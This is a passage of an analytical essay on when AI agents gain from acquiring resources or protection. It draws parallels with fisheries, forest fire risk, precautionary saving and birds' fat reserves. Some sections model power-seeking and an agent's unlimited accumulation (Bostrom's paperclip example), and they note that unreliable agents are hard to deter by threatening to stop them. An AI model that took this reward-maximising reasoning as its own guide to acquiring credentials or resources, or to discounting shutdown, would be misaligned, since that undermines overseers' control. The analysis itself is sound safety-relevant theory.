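The parameter for the overall level of the hazard cancels again, leaving only the shape k. With k = 0.6, the agent in the example could spend about 110 steps, compared with 100 under a constant hazard. The rule also holds if some tasks are easy and others hard. An agent should make the same choice whether its task has a hazard of 0.1% or 1%, so it can apply the rule without knowing which.

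### Reward along the way

Many agents do work that has value before the end of the run. An agent that answers customers' messages, for example, earns reward for each answer until it breaks down. By contrast, a coding agent earns its reward only on completion if users judge it by whether the finished program passes its tests.

Suppose an agent earns one unit for every step of work it begins, with no end date. With a constant hazard it expects to earn 1/h in total. If it first spends c unpaid steps on the resource, it expects to earn

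(1 − h)^c / (h(1 − r)).

Acquiring the resource raises the agent's expected total only if (1 − h)^c is greater than 1 − r. If the resource halves the hazard, the agent will last twice as long on average once it has it, so it needs a better than even chance of surviving until then. This means that acquiring the resource must take less time than the agent's half-life. At a 1% hazard, the half-life is 69 steps, and spending 20 steps to acquire the resource raises the expected total from 100 to 164. At 5%, the half-life is 13.5 steps, and spending the same 20 steps lowers the total from 20 to about 14. The break-even hazard for a 20-step acquisition is about 3.4%.

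So the discount applies again when the agent has income to lose. The very unreliable agent gives up 20 steps of income, most of its expected lifetime earnings, and will probably fail before it benefits.

A fixed end date makes the purchase unattractive to very reliable agents too. The next table compares the expected total without and with the resource, first for an agent with no end date and then for one with 200 steps altogether, of which the purchase uses up 20:

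| | h = 0.1% | h = 1% | h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | 1,000 → 1,960 | 100 → 164 | 20 → 14 |
| 200 steps in all | 181 → 169 | 87 → 97 | 20 → 14 |

Only the agent with an intermediate failure rate gains from lowering it. With 200 steps in all, the most reliable agent would probably have survived to the end anyway, so it gives up 20 steps of reward for very little benefit.

Theoretical work on AI and power has mostly assumed that agents receive rewards along the way. It typically uses a discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a reward for each step it is delayed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who conjectured that when this factor is close to 1, optimal behaviour tends to involve accumulating resources at other agents' expense. The paper notes that they gave no extended argument for this.

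A constant hazard h has the same effect as a discount factor of 1 − h. The agent with no end date therefore accumulates less at a hazard of 5% than at 1%, as the conjecture might lead us to expect. But a higher hazard does not reduce defensive acquisition by an agent that earns its reward on completion, because the discount then lowers the value of both acquiring and not acquiring.

### The reducible share

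The calculations so far assume that the resource acts on the whole hazard. Now let s be the reducible share of the hazard, and let the resource remove a fraction r of that share only. For an agent that earns its reward on completion, the condition becomes c < rsT, or

s > c/(rT).

With the same numbers as before, the reducible share must exceed 20% for acquiring the resource to raise the chance of success, and the level of the hazard again makes no difference. If an agent has a 1% hazard and 80% of it is reducible, acquiring the resource raises its chance of success from 0.13 to 0.25. If only 10% is reducible, acquiring the resource lowers that chance to 0.12, because the 20 extra steps cause more failures than the resource prevents.

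The main weakness in the claim that unreliable agents have more reason to acquire resources is that it assumes resources can prevent their extra failures. An agent that fails more often because its internet connection keeps dropping has more use for a spare connection, but one that fails more often because it misunderstands instructions does not.

Developers therefore need to know more than an agent's overall failure rate. They would have to sort its failures by cause, or run the same tasks with and without the resource. Even a careful comparison of success rates could mislead them if the agent was given the resource in the test but would have to use some of its steps to get it in real use.

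### Risk that the acquisition creates

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that if an agent gains new options without giving anything up, and its existing options stay as good as before, the best outcome it can expect cannot get worse. In practice, acquiring options can take time, change the environment and provoke responses from others, in which case this result no longer applies.

Suppose the resource adds a hazard of a per step, perhaps because it comes with credentials that the agent might misuse. If the whole of the original hazard is reducible, the resource raises the chance of success when

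c/T + a/h < r.

The condition now depends on h again, and a higher h makes the resource more likely to be worthwhile. The new risk is the same size for every agent, so it is larger relative to a small existing hazard. With an added hazard of 0.05% per step, the resource is worthwhile only for agents whose original hazard is above 0.125%. Acquiring it lowers the chance of success from 0.82 to 0.80 for an agent with an original hazard of 0.1%, but raises it from 0.13 to 0.27 for an agent at 1%.

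The effect is almost identical if requesting the credentials carries a one-off 10% chance that a user or a security system ends the run, because 0.05% per step over 200 steps also adds up to about 10%.

The same calculation shows that an unreliable agent is hard to deter by threatening to stop it. To cancel the advantage of the resource, the chance of ending the run would have to be at least 8% for an agent with a 0.1% hazard, 55% at a 1% hazard, and 98% at a 5% hazard. An agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by being stopped. In the worst case, the 5% hazard, a penalty that applies whether or not the agent finishes is more effective. The resource adds only 0.2 percentage points to that agent's chance of success, so a penalty of 1% of the reward would outweigh it.

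Sometimes the danger lasts only as long as the acquisition itself. Thinning a stand of trees, for example, can temporarily increase the risk of fire. Reed and Apaloo (1989), in *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing*, modelled this and found that the best policy alternates between thinning at the maximum rate and not thinning at all. In their model, the fire hazard rises by a fixed amount during thinning, however little the forester cuts, so thinning slowly prolongs the danger for no benefit. By the same reasoning, an agent that needs a dangerous permission for several jobs should do them together and then give the permission up.

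### Fisheries and the ambiguous case

Resource economists encountered the conflict between discounting and prevention long before AI agents existed. A fishery can collapse suddenly, as Peru's anchoveta fishery did. This risk gives the manager a reason to catch fish now, before they disappear. But if a larger stock is less likely to collapse, the risk also gives the manager a reason to leave more fish in the sea.

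Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, divided such problems into four cases. The manager may or may not be able to influence the hazard by changing the size of the stock, and the disaster may wipe the stock out or merely slow its growth. They obtained these results for the manager's best response to the risk:

| | Fixed hazard | Hazard that falls as the stock grows |
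|---|---|---|
| The stock collapses completely | Catch more | Could go either way |
| The stock survives but grows more slowly | No change | Catch less |

If the risk of a collapse doesn't depend on how many fish are left, and a collapse would wipe them all out, any fish left in the sea may be gone before anyone can catch them. The risk then acts like a higher discount rate, giving the manager a reason to catch fish sooner. If the disaster only slows growth, uncaught fish survive and sell for the same price afterwards, so the manager has no reason to hurry. If leaving more fish also makes that disaster less likely, the only remaining motive is to reduce the risk, and the manager should catch less.

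An influenceable hazard of total collapse combines both motives. Reed and Echavarría Heras (1992), in *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, give an equation for the best stock size in this case. If the cost of catching a fish does not depend on how many there are, it reduces to

G′(x) = δ + λ(x) + λ′(x)G(x)/(δ + λ(x)).

Here x is the stock, G(x) is its yearly growth, δ is the discount rate and λ(x) is the hazard. G′, the extra growth from one more fish, falls as the stock gets larger, so anything that raises the right-hand side makes the best stock smaller. The term λ(x), which is the unreliability discount in another setting, does this. The last term is negative because the hazard falls as the stock grows, so it makes the best stock larger. Its size depends on how much one more fish lowers the hazard, λ′, and on the value of the future catches that a collapse would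 destroy, G/(δ + λ).

Either term can be the larger, as a numerical example shows. Suppose the stock x, measured as a fraction of the most the sea can hold, grows by x(1 − x) a year, and the discount rate is 5%. With no risk, the best stock is 47.5% of capacity. A constant hazard of 10% a year lowers it to 42.5%. If the hazard falls only slightly as the stock grows, from 11% in an empty sea to 9% in a full one, the best stock is 44%, still lower than with no risk. But if the hazard falls from 20% to zero over the same range, the best stock is 62.5%.

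According to Nkuiya and Diekert (2023), in *Stochastic growth and regime shift risk in renewable resource management*, whether to be cautious depends on how likely caution is to prevent the collapse. They also report Sakamoto's finding that competition strengthens this effect. Harvesters who share a stock grab what they can when disaster looks hard to avoid, and become more cautious and cooperative when it looks avoidable.

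The severity of the disaster matters too. Reed and H. R. Clarke studied an economy whose pollution could trigger an irreversible environmental collapse. The risk of collapse made it optimal to pollute more if pollution didn't affect the chance of collapse, but less if pollution raised that chance and the collapse was bad enough.

*Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* (de Zeeuw and Zemel, 2012) uses a related pollution model and traces the ambiguous results to "doomsday" events that destroy all value. When the event instead made pollution more harmful but left the economy running, the threat always reduced emissions. If the hazard depended strongly on pollution, the best policy was to emit less before the event than after it, even though pollution did more harm afterward, because by then there was nothing left to prevent.

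These results depend partly on Polasky and colleagues' assumption that the price and cost per fish are constant, so that revenue rises in proportion to the catch. Nkuiya and Diekert cite later papers showing that, without this assumption, the threat of slower growth can also justify catching more.

An AI agent that loses everything if its attempt fails, but can lower the chance of failure, belongs in the ambiguous case, where lowering that chance may or may not be worthwhile. The timing of the reward helps explain why. A fishery earns income every year, so protecting the stock means giving up part of the catch now. An agent that earns its reward on completion gives up no earlier income, and whether lowering the risk is worthwhile for it depends only on the number of steps.

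An agent that can restart after a failure with its tools and accounts intact is more like the fishery whose stock survives. The agent loses only time and progress, so it has less reason to discount its investments, even if it fails often.

### Forests and the timing of protection

Timber is closer to a task with one reward at the end, since a landowner earns little from a stand of trees until the harvest. Fire risk normally encourages an earlier harvest. *Wildfire risk making timberland less valuable, long harvest rotations less feasible* (Lundeberg, 2025) describes a model of Douglas-fir plantations in the Pacific Northwest by researchers at Oregon State University. The most profitable harvest age was 65 years without wildfire risk and 24 years in the worst case, which combined high fire risk with unstable timber prices.

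When landowners can protect their trees, a higher risk of fire can lead them to harvest later instead of earlier. Amacher, Malik and Haight (2005), in *Not Getting Burned*, added fuel management, such as clearing out flammable material, to the standard model. In their simulations, the best harvest age rose with the risk of fire, and landowners did best to plant fewer trees per acre. Fuel management in this model reduced the losses from a fire but not the chance of one.

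Reed also worked out when a landowner should pay for fire protection. In one version, spending lowers the fire hazard only while it continues, as with paying for a lookout. If the natural hazard is constant and the owner replants after each harvest or fire, the best level of spending rises as the trees age, because a fire would destroy more the closer they are to harvest. In some cases the owner should spend nothing at first.

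In the other version, from Reed's *Optimal investment in the protection of a vulnerable biological resource* (1989), protection is a lasting asset, like a firebreak, that wears out slowly and brings diminishing returns. In his example, reported by Reed and Echavarría Heras, the owner should invest a large amount at the start, then invest at an increasing rate, and stop some time before the harvest.

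The break-even rule for agents has a similar cut-off. Once a task is under way, only the remaining steps can benefit from a new resource. If the resource takes 20 steps to acquire and halves the hazard, it is worthwhile only while more than 40 steps of the task remain. An agent that earns its reward on completion should therefore acquire lasting protection early, even if the agent is unreliable. Protection that takes extra effort at every step, such as getting a second opinion on each action, is worth more near the end, when a failure would waste an attempt that has almost succeeded.

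*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analysed agents that must stop when their resources run out. When resources were low, the best policy was generally cautious if a long time remained. If little time was left, the best policy was to take risks, because the agents did not bear the full loss when it exceeded what they had. An agent that is nearly out of budget and close to its deadline may therefore do better to gamble on finishing than to protect itself.

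### When accumulation stops

Because the break-even rule does not depend on the hazard, an agent that has just halved its hazard has the same reason to halve it again. Suppose an agent with a hazard of 1% per step can keep acquiring protection before it starts its 200-step task, and each acquisition takes 20 steps and then halves the remaining hazard. Its chance of success rises from 0.13 to 0.30 after one acquisition, to 0.45 after two and to 0.55 after three. Each further acquisition raises the chance, which approaches 0.67 without reaching it. Earlier acquisitions are more dangerous than later ones because the hazard is higher while they take place.

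In practice the agent would run out of worthwhile purchases fairly soon, because part of the hazard can't be reduced. If 0.2 percentage points of the 1% are irreducible, the reducible share starts at 80% and falls with each purchase, to 67%, 50%, 33% and then 20%. At 20% another purchase only breaks even, so the agent gains nothing from a fifth. A 250-step limit on the whole run would stop it sooner, because it would have time for only two purchases and the task.

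Even if purchases could reduce the whole hazard, a small fee for each would eventually stop the agent from buying more. The sixth purchase adds about 1.6 percentage points to its chance of success and the seventh adds about 0.8, so the agent should stop at six if each purchase costs 1% of the reward. If each costs 5%, it should stop at four.

Bostrom's best-known example of unlimited accumulation has no such limits. He imagined a superintelligent AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. Even after making them, the AI could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly or that its memories were accurate. Another check would always make success slightly more probable, and more computing power would allow more checks. If nothing else mattered to the AI, it could go on building computers indefinitely to reduce an ever smaller doubt.

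An obvious reply is that the AI should eventually stop checking if each check uses up anything it values. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI has miscounted, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. If a check means giving up a millionth of what success is worth to the AI, four checks are worthwhile and a fifth is not. If it means giving up only a trillionth, the AI should still stop after ten. Each check is a tenth as useful as the one before, so making the sacrifice a million times smaller justifies only six more checks.

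Bostrom's argument already allows for the downsides of acquiring resources. His 2012 paper describes an AI that has to make 32 paperclips and says it could pursue unlimited resources if doing so had no relevant downside for it. The disagreement is about whether an AI could ever acquire resources without such a downside. If its goal is to make a million paperclips every year, seizing resources to check this year's count could provoke people to shut it down before next year's production. That danger would soon outweigh its remaining doubt about the count. A deadline also limits the checking, because nothing the AI does after the deadline can change whether it met the goal.

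The reply is weaker for a goal that the AI has to achieve only once, with no deadline. If the AI has probably made its paperclips already, and being shut down would not unmake them, it has little to lose by continuing to check. The designers would then have to add a penalty themselves, for example by reducing the AI's reward for every unit of computing power it uses. Costs that fall only on other people would not have the same effect. A cloud computing bill gives an agent no reason to stop if its owner pays and the agent's reward does not depend on the bill.

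## Precautionary saving and how far the parallel holds

People deciding how much to save face a conflict like that of an unreliable agent. The risk of losing their income usually leads them to save more, while a higher risk of dying before they can spend the money leads them to save less. Economists have studied both risks since the 1960s. Their results do not carry over directly to AI agents, because savings only soften a loss, whereas a backup or a second login often prevents one.

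### Risky income and prudence

Precautionary saving is the extra saving people do because their future income or needs are uncertain. *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments* (Heinzel and Peter, 2022) traces the idea back to John Maynard Keynes and John Hicks. Hayne Leland in 1968 and Agnar Sandmo in 1970 were among the first to analyse it mathematically.

A small example shows how it works. A person lives for two periods, earns 1 in the first, and can carry savings into the second without interest. Spending an amount c in either period gives satisfaction, or utility, of ln c. If the person will also earn 1 in the second period, the best plan is to save nothing. Now suppose the second income will be either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chance. The average is still 1, but the person should choose the savings s that maximise

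ln(1 − s) + ½ ln(1.5 + s) + ½ ln(0.5 + s).

The answer is (√1.5 − 1)/2, or about 0.11, so the risk alone makes the person save 11% of the first income.

The reason is marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from spending a little more, which is 1/c here. When the second income is certain, marginal utility is 1 in both periods. When that income is risky, marginal utility in the second period is either 2/3 or 2, which averages 4/3. A little extra money is therefore worth a third more later than now. The average goes up because 1/c is convex, so it rises more when spending falls by half a unit than it drops when spending rises by half a unit.

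Economists call this property prudence. Following a 1990 paper by Miles Kimball, they define it as convex marginal utility, or a nonnegative third derivative of utility (u‴ ≥ 0).

Risk aversion makes people willing to pay to get rid of a risk, while prudence makes them prepare for a risk they have to bear. A person can be risk-averse without being prudent. Someone whose marginal utility from spending c is the straight line 2 − c dislikes risk, because each extra unit of spending is worth less than the one before. But their marginal utility at incomes of 1.5 and 0.5 averages 1, the same as at a certain income of 1, so the risk causes no extra saving.

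### The risk of dying first

Now give the same person a 25% chance of dying before the second period, and no heirs. Money saved for that period is useful only three-quarters of the time, so its average marginal utility falls from 4/3 to exactly 1. That equals the marginal utility of spending today, and the person saves nothing. The four combinations give these savings:

| | Certain to survive | 25% chance of dying |
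|---|---|---|
| Second income is 1 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Second income is 1.5 or 0.5 | 0.11 | 0 |

The negative figure means the person would like to borrow. Income risk raises saving in both columns, and the risk of death lowers it in both rows.

Menahem Yaari began the formal study of saving under an uncertain lifetime in 1965. Models in this tradition have to restrict borrowing, because people could otherwise die in debt. Leung (2000) explains in *Why Do Some Households Save So Little?* that the chance of dying then adds to the rate at which a person discounts the future, just as the hazard rate does in the unreliability discount.

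Yaari also considered annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives. The savings of buyers who die early go to those who survive, so in the example a fair annuity pays a survivor 1.33 for every unit saved. The person would then save about 0.10 despite the risk of death. A wish to leave money to heirs can also keep people saving. An agent is in a similar position if its unused tools pass to another copy working towards the same goal.

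Income risk and mortality can appear in one formula. Caballero (1991), in *Earnings Uncertainty and Aggregate Wealth Accumulation*, used a form of utility for which the two effects simply add up. With no interest, a person plans to raise spending each year by

θσ²/2 − ln(1/p)/θ,

where θ measures aversion to risk, σ is the typical size of a yearly shock to income, and p is the chance of surviving the year. A steeper planned rise means saving more when young. The first term is the precautionary motive, and the second is the discount for mortality.

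The two effects cancel when ln(1/p) = θ²σ²/2. Caballero thought that American data fitted a relative risk aversion of about 3 and yearly income shocks of about 10%. At those values, a 4.4% yearly chance of death would cancel the precautionary motive. People of working age face a far lower risk of death than that, so income risk should dominate for them. For an agent with a high failure rate, the chance of failure could easily outweigh the precautionary motive.

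### Living longer than expected

Uncertainty about how long they will live gives people reasons both to save less and to save more. They may die before spending their savings, but they may also live longer than they expect and run out of money.

Someone who has 2 units to live on, no other income and exactly two periods to live does best to spend 1 in each. If the person will instead live for either one period or three, with equal chance, the average is still two. With logarithmic utility, the reason to save (life may be long) and the reason to spend (it may be short) cancel, and first-period spending stays at 1. With a relative risk aversion of 4 (logarithmic utility has 1), it falls to 0.75, because running out of money in a long life would be so painful. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, it rises to 1.33.

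Leung proved that retired people with a pension, no heirs and no annuity must use up all their savings before the oldest age they could reach and then live on the pension, because the risk of dying soon eventually outweighs any reason to save. In his simulations, a retiree with logarithmic utility, savings worth five years of pension income and a discount rate equal to the interest rate ran out of savings at 79. With twice the death rate, the savings ran out at 75.

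This conflicted with an influential 1981 study by James Davies, which used uncertain lifetimes to explain why many old people spend their savings slowly. Leung and Davies both compared an uncertain lifetime with a certain one of the same expected length. The uncertainty raised spending in only a quarter of the cases Davies calculated, but in nearly all of those Leung reported.

Leung argued that Davies had failed to model the date when savings run out. But Leung accepted that this omission might not explain the whole disagreement, because he had also used a different mortality curve and assumed a level pension rather than Davies's falling one.

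The dispute has little bearing on the unreliability discount, because it concerns lifetimes that vary more around the same average, whereas a higher failure rate shortens an agent's expected run. In Leung's model, a higher death rate always makes people run down their savings sooner. For an agent, the equivalent of living longer than expected is a task that takes more steps than expected, and that possibility is a reason to keep part of its budget in reserve.

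Caballero's results show how strong this motive can be. He added a 1% yearly risk of death to his model but raised the maximum adult lifetime from 50 years to 69, so life expectancy stayed the same. Wealth rose from 3.1 to 9.2 times yearly consumption, mainly because people had to prepare for more years in which their income could fall.

How much people save depends on their preferences as well as the risks they face. *A Bird in the Hand is Worth Two in the Grave*, a preliminary paper by Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand (2016), models mortality, income and investment risk together over a person's life. In the model, people who are more averse to risk save less. They give more weight to bad outcomes, so the effect on their saving depends on what they would do if the bad outcome were certain. Someone sure of a low income would save more, while someone sure of an early death would save less.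 Mortality risk has the larger effect in this model because an early death does far more harm than a pay cut.

### Why saving stops at a target

People who fear losing income save only up to a point. Carroll (1992), in *The Buffer-Stock Theory of Saving*, explained why with a model of people who are both prudent and impatient. They would borrow to spend more now if their income were certain, but because it is uncertain, they are afraid to let their savings fall too low. They therefore have a target level of wealth. Below it, fear is stronger than impatience and they save, while above it impatience is stronger and they spend.

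The target depends on how likely a disaster is. Using American survey data, Carroll found that a household's income from sources other than capital fell to less than a tenth of its usual level in 0.65% of yearly observations, often after unemployment, injury or illness. In his simulations, changing the chance of such an event had a large effect on saving, even when expected income stayed the same.

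Impatience is essential to the result. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, work out how much of it a person needs. If income has no permanent shocks, their condition for an individual target reduces to

(Rβ)^(1/γ) < G.

R is 1 plus the interest rate, β is the weight a person gives to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, γ is relative risk aversion, and G is 1 plus the growth rate of income. The condition means that, without risk, the person would want spending to grow more slowly than income. If it fails, wealth may grow without limit relative to income.

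A risk of death can make a person impatient enough to meet the condition. For a person with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), an interest rate of 3%, a β of 0.99 and no income growth, the left side is about 1.02, so the condition fails. A 3% yearly chance of dying reduces the effective β to 0.96 and the left side to 0.99, so the condition holds.

An agent's failure rate could limit its reserves in the same way, because the risk of failing altogether would make it less willing to wait. The risk of losing only part of its resources would instead give it a reason to hold more. An agent that almost never fails, has no deadline and does not otherwise prefer early rewards would lack this limit, so only the effort or expense of acquiring more resources would make it stop.

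### Evidence from households

Carroll also compared his theory with American data. People said they wanted to save more, and did save more, when fears of unemployment were high or rising, even after he allowed for how fast they expected incomes to grow. The model explained short-run changes in spending less well, unless people were assumed to adjust slowly to new fears.

Insurance offers another test, because people who face less risk should save less. *Unequal benefits* examined a merger of urban and rural health insurance in its study of rural China. After the merger, households in the top three-fifths by consumption held a smaller share of their wealth in liquid assets, the study's measure of precautionary saving. The poorest two-fifths showed no significant change. The risk here was medical bills rather than lost income, but the theory predicts the same response.

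Direct estimates of prudence vary widely. The usual measure, relative prudence, is −c u‴/u″, which equals 2 for logarithmic utility. Heinzel and Peter report that Karen Dynan's largest estimate from American spending data was 0.312, and that she could not rule out zero. A British study gave values of 1.78 to 2.33, and a study of hypothetical choices gave 7.32 to 8.65. As one explanation, Heinzel and Peter suggest that people's saving may reveal only part of their prudence, because they can also respond to risk by buying insurance or taking precautions.

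The best evidence on mortality comes from Huntington disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age. A child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting the mutation. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people at this risk who had inherited the mutation with those who had not. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. The estimated elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, so a 10% shorter life expectancy went with about 10% less college attendance.

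The same disease also makes people buy more long-term care insurance. *Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) found that carriers of the mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own it. The disease therefore discouraged investments whose benefits take decades to arrive, but encouraged spending on protection against the harm it would cause. Price was probably part of the reason, because insurance is a bargain for people who know they are more likely to claim than the insurer assumes. Insurance also limits the damage from the disease without making the disease less likely, so the finding supports only part of the case for defensive acquisition.

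### Prudence and prevention

Prudent people can be reluctant to spend money on prevention because it is gone even if the loss happens anyway, whereas savings are available whatever happens. Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, concluded that prudence and prevention "tend to be opponents rather than allies".

Suppose a person has 10 units of money and a 55% chance of losing 5 of them, and can pay 0.5 to lower that chance to 45%. Average wealth is 7.25 either way, and the variance, the usual measure of how spread out outcomes are, is also the same. Someone who cares only about the average and the variance is therefore indifferent between paying and not paying.

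A prudent person with logarithmic utility should refuse to pay 0.5 for prevention, because paying would lower the worst outcome from 5 to 4.5. The most they would pay is 0.46. But if the same 0.5 lowered the chance of loss from 15% to 5%, they would accept, and would pay up to 0.64, because prevention would then reduce the variance considerably, which appeals to anyone who dislikes risk.

Later work confirmed that the answer depends on the size of the risk and the strength of prudence. *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited* shows that a prudent person makes more effort than a risk-neutral one only if prudence is below a threshold. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, Hofmann and Peter (2016) considered people who could also save. Those with more sharply curved utility always spent more on limiting damage, but spent more on prevention only if the loss was unlikely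 enough.

The timing of the payment can reverse the result. *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model* (Menegatti, 2009) assumes that people pay for prevention one period before the loss may occur. The payment then leaves them no poorer when the danger arrives, and prudence increases prevention. *Optimal self-protection in two periods* (Peter, 2017) also allows people to save, and prudence reduces prevention again, because people who spend more on prevention save less and are poorer later.

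An agent with a single budget for its whole task is closer to Peter's case, because computing power used on a backup is unavailable when something goes wrong. An agent with a separate setup budget that it cannot carry over is closer to Menegatti's.

In most experiments, prudent people spend less on prevention. *Prudence and prevention* (Krieger and Mayrhofer, 2017) reports this result from a laboratory. Takehito Masuda and Eungik Lee varied the timing of the loss and found too little prevention whether the loss came early or late, contrary to what Menegatti's model would suggest. According to *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity*, they doubted that standard utility theory could explain this and suggested that people misjudge probabilities.

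Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *Prudence and Prevention* (Mayrhofer and Schmitz, 2020) used a Dutch survey in which people had chosen between lotteries. In one choice, they had an even chance of winning €90 or €60 and had to add a gamble, to win or lose €20, to one of the prizes. Prudent people add it to the €90 prize, where they can better afford a loss.

Of those who made the prudent choice in at least four of five such questions, 32.5% had a flu vaccination in the previous year, compared with 39.3% of those who made it at most once. The gap was 23 percentage points among 153 people aged 41 to 59 who were ill or in poor health. Most of these results were significant only at the 10% level. In the version published in 2025, Mayrhofer and Schmitz report the link between prudence and lower vaccination rates for people who are over 60 or chronically ill, but not for younger,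 healthy people.

This is probably not the mechanism Eeckhoudt and Gollier described. In their theory, prudent people invest less in prevention because it uses up money they may need later. But the link appeared among high-risk groups, who get the flu vaccine free from the Dutch health system. Prudent people may differ from others in some other way, such as how they judge the vaccine's side effects.

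### An agent that can only succeed or fail

If an agent is rewarded only for completing its task, its expected reward is proportional to its chance of success. Its utility is not a curved function of money, so it cannot be prudent in Kimball's sense. It has reason to acquire resources only if they raise its chance of success.

This changes who will pay the most for prevention. Suppose an agent earns 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that whatever it spends on protection comes out of the 10. If it fails, it ends up with nothing whether or not it spent on protection, so the spending matters only if it succeeds. The next table shows the most this agent would pay to cut its chance of failing by ten percentage points. It also shows the most the person with logarithmic utility would pay for the same reduction in the chance of losing 5 of 10 units.

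| Chance of failure or loss | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| From 15% to 5% | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| From 55% to 45% | 0.46 | 1.82 |
| From 95% to 85% | 0.36 | 6.67 |

Unlike the person, who pays less for protection as the danger grows, the agent gives up more. A person who loses half their money still has to live on the rest, so the payment hurts most when prevention fails. The agent's unspent resources are worthless after a failure, so an agent that will probably fail loses little by spending them. If the resources spent on protection were subtracted from its reward on failed attempts too, the agent would give up as much as 1.0 in all three cases. Whether unreliable agents will give up more for protection therefore depends on how their reward accounts for resources used in failed attempts.

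An agent scored only on success can still behave as though it were prudent. Suppose the computing power that a task needs is uncertain and follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. The agent succeeds if its budget covers the need. Now make the budget uncertain as well, so that a coin flip adds or removes 20 units:

| Planned budget | Success, budget certain | Success, budget uncertain | Gain from 10 extra units, budget certain | Gain from 10 extra units, budget uncertain |
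|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.3% | 8.0% | 4.4 points | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 19.1 points | 12.1 points |
| 140 | 97.7% | 92.0% | 1.7 points | 4.6 points |

At 140 units, the agent resembles a prudent saver. Uncertainty lowers its chance of success and makes a reserve of 10 units nearly three times as valuable. At 100 units, the same uncertainty makes the reserve less valuable, because the agent is likely to end up either well short of what it needs or well above it, and in either case 10 more units would seldom change the outcome. So whether a riskier budget encourages an agent to accumulate depends on how close the agent already is to having enough.

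At 60 units, the agent gains from the uncertainty itself. It should choose the coin flip over 10 extra units for certain, because the coin flip gives it an 8.0% chance of success instead of 6.7%. An agent at 140 units should take the 10 units. The 60-unit agent's choice resembles the last-minute gambling of agents that are almost out of resources in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*.

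A person with logarithmic utility would never accept a gamble that might leave them with nothing, however good the odds, because ln c falls without limit as c approaches zero. But an agent scored only on success does equally badly whether it ends with nothing or one unit short of what it needs.

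## Fat reserves in birds as a test of the argument

A small bird in winter either survives until spring or dies, much as an agent scored only on success either succeeds or fails. The bird's main reserve is body fat, which keeps it alive when snow or storms stop it feeding but can also make it easier for predators to catch. If the objection to the discount argument is right, any process that favours survivors should favour reserves that prevent failures, even if nobody calculates their value. Natural selection is such a process, and biologists have spent about forty years studying how it has shaped fat storage in birds.

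### Starvation and predation

Lima (1986), in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, treated a wintering bird's weight as a compromise between the risks of starvation and predation. Fat lets a bird survive longer without food, but a leaner bird needs less energy, so it spends less time feeding in the open, and it is probably better at escaping an attack. In Lima's simulation, the safest weight rose when food shortages were more frequent or severe, and fell when there were more predators or the weather was warmer. This would explain why wild birds usually carry less fat than they could.

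*The influence of the starvation–predation trade‐off on the relationship between ambient temperature* gives a simple formula for the death rate:

μ = φS(τ) + ραβ.

The first term represents starvation. φ is how often something stops the bird feeding, τ is how long its reserves last, and S(τ) is the chance that an interruption outlasts them. The second term represents predation. ρ is the share of time the bird spends foraging, α is how often predators attack during that time, and β is the chance that an attack kills the bird. More fat lowers the first term by raising τ, but it may raise ρ and β.

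An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms interact. Suppose something stops a bird feeding once every 50 days, for one day on average, with longer interruptions exponentially rarer. Predators kill a bird with no fat at a rate of 0.1% a day, and each day's worth of fat, x, adds 0.02 percentage points. The daily death rate is then

0.02e^(−x) + 0.001 + 0.0002x,

which is lowest when the bird carries ln 100, or about 4.6, days' worth of fat. Changing the dangers gives these results:

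| | Best reserve | Daily risk of starving | Daily risk from predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 4.6 days | 0.02% | 0.19% |
| Twice as many feeding interruptions | 5.3 days | 0.02% | 0.21% |
| Twice as many predators | 3.9 days | 0.04% | 0.36% |
| An extra 0.1% risk that fat does not affect | 4.6 days | 0.02% | 0.29% |

All three changes make the bird's life more dangerous, but only the extra interruptions give it a reason to store more fat. The risk that fat does not affect leaves the best amount of fat unchanged. A bird that dies in midwinter gains nothing from having been thin, unlike a fishery manager, who keeps the income from fish caught before a collapse.

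A bird with the best fat reserve is about ten times as likely to die from predators as from hunger. When interruptions become more common, it stores enough extra fat to keep its risk of starving the same, but the extra fat raises its risk from predators. A low rate of starvation is therefore not evidence that birds carry too much fat.

### Unpredictable food

According to the insurance hypothesis, humans and other vertebrates evolved to store more fat when access to food is unpredictable. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) reviews the evidence, much of which comes from starlings. In one 19-week experiment, researchers took away the birds' food for five hours at random times on five days a week. By the last week, these birds had gained about 2.7% in weight relative to birds with constant food, even though they ate slightly less. They also regrew feathers more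 slowly, which suggests that they diverted energy from maintaining their bodies to storing fat. In four other experiments, starlings gained about 3% within a week of their food becoming unpredictable.

Birds do not always gain weight in experiments that make their access to food unpredictable. Zebra finches do not. Starlings gained weight when researchers cut their daily feeding time unpredictably by 29%, but lost weight when the cut was 40%, presumably because they could no longer eat enough to build a reserve.

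These experiments made food both irregular and unpredictable, so they could not show which mattered. Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025) separated irregularity from unpredictability in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food deprivation improves body-weight regulation*. They kept 16 adult starlings in individual cages with automatic feeders, in two groups of eight. On 16 of 32 days, in an irregular order, every bird went without food for five hours, starting at a random hour. Otherwise it could eat as much as it liked.

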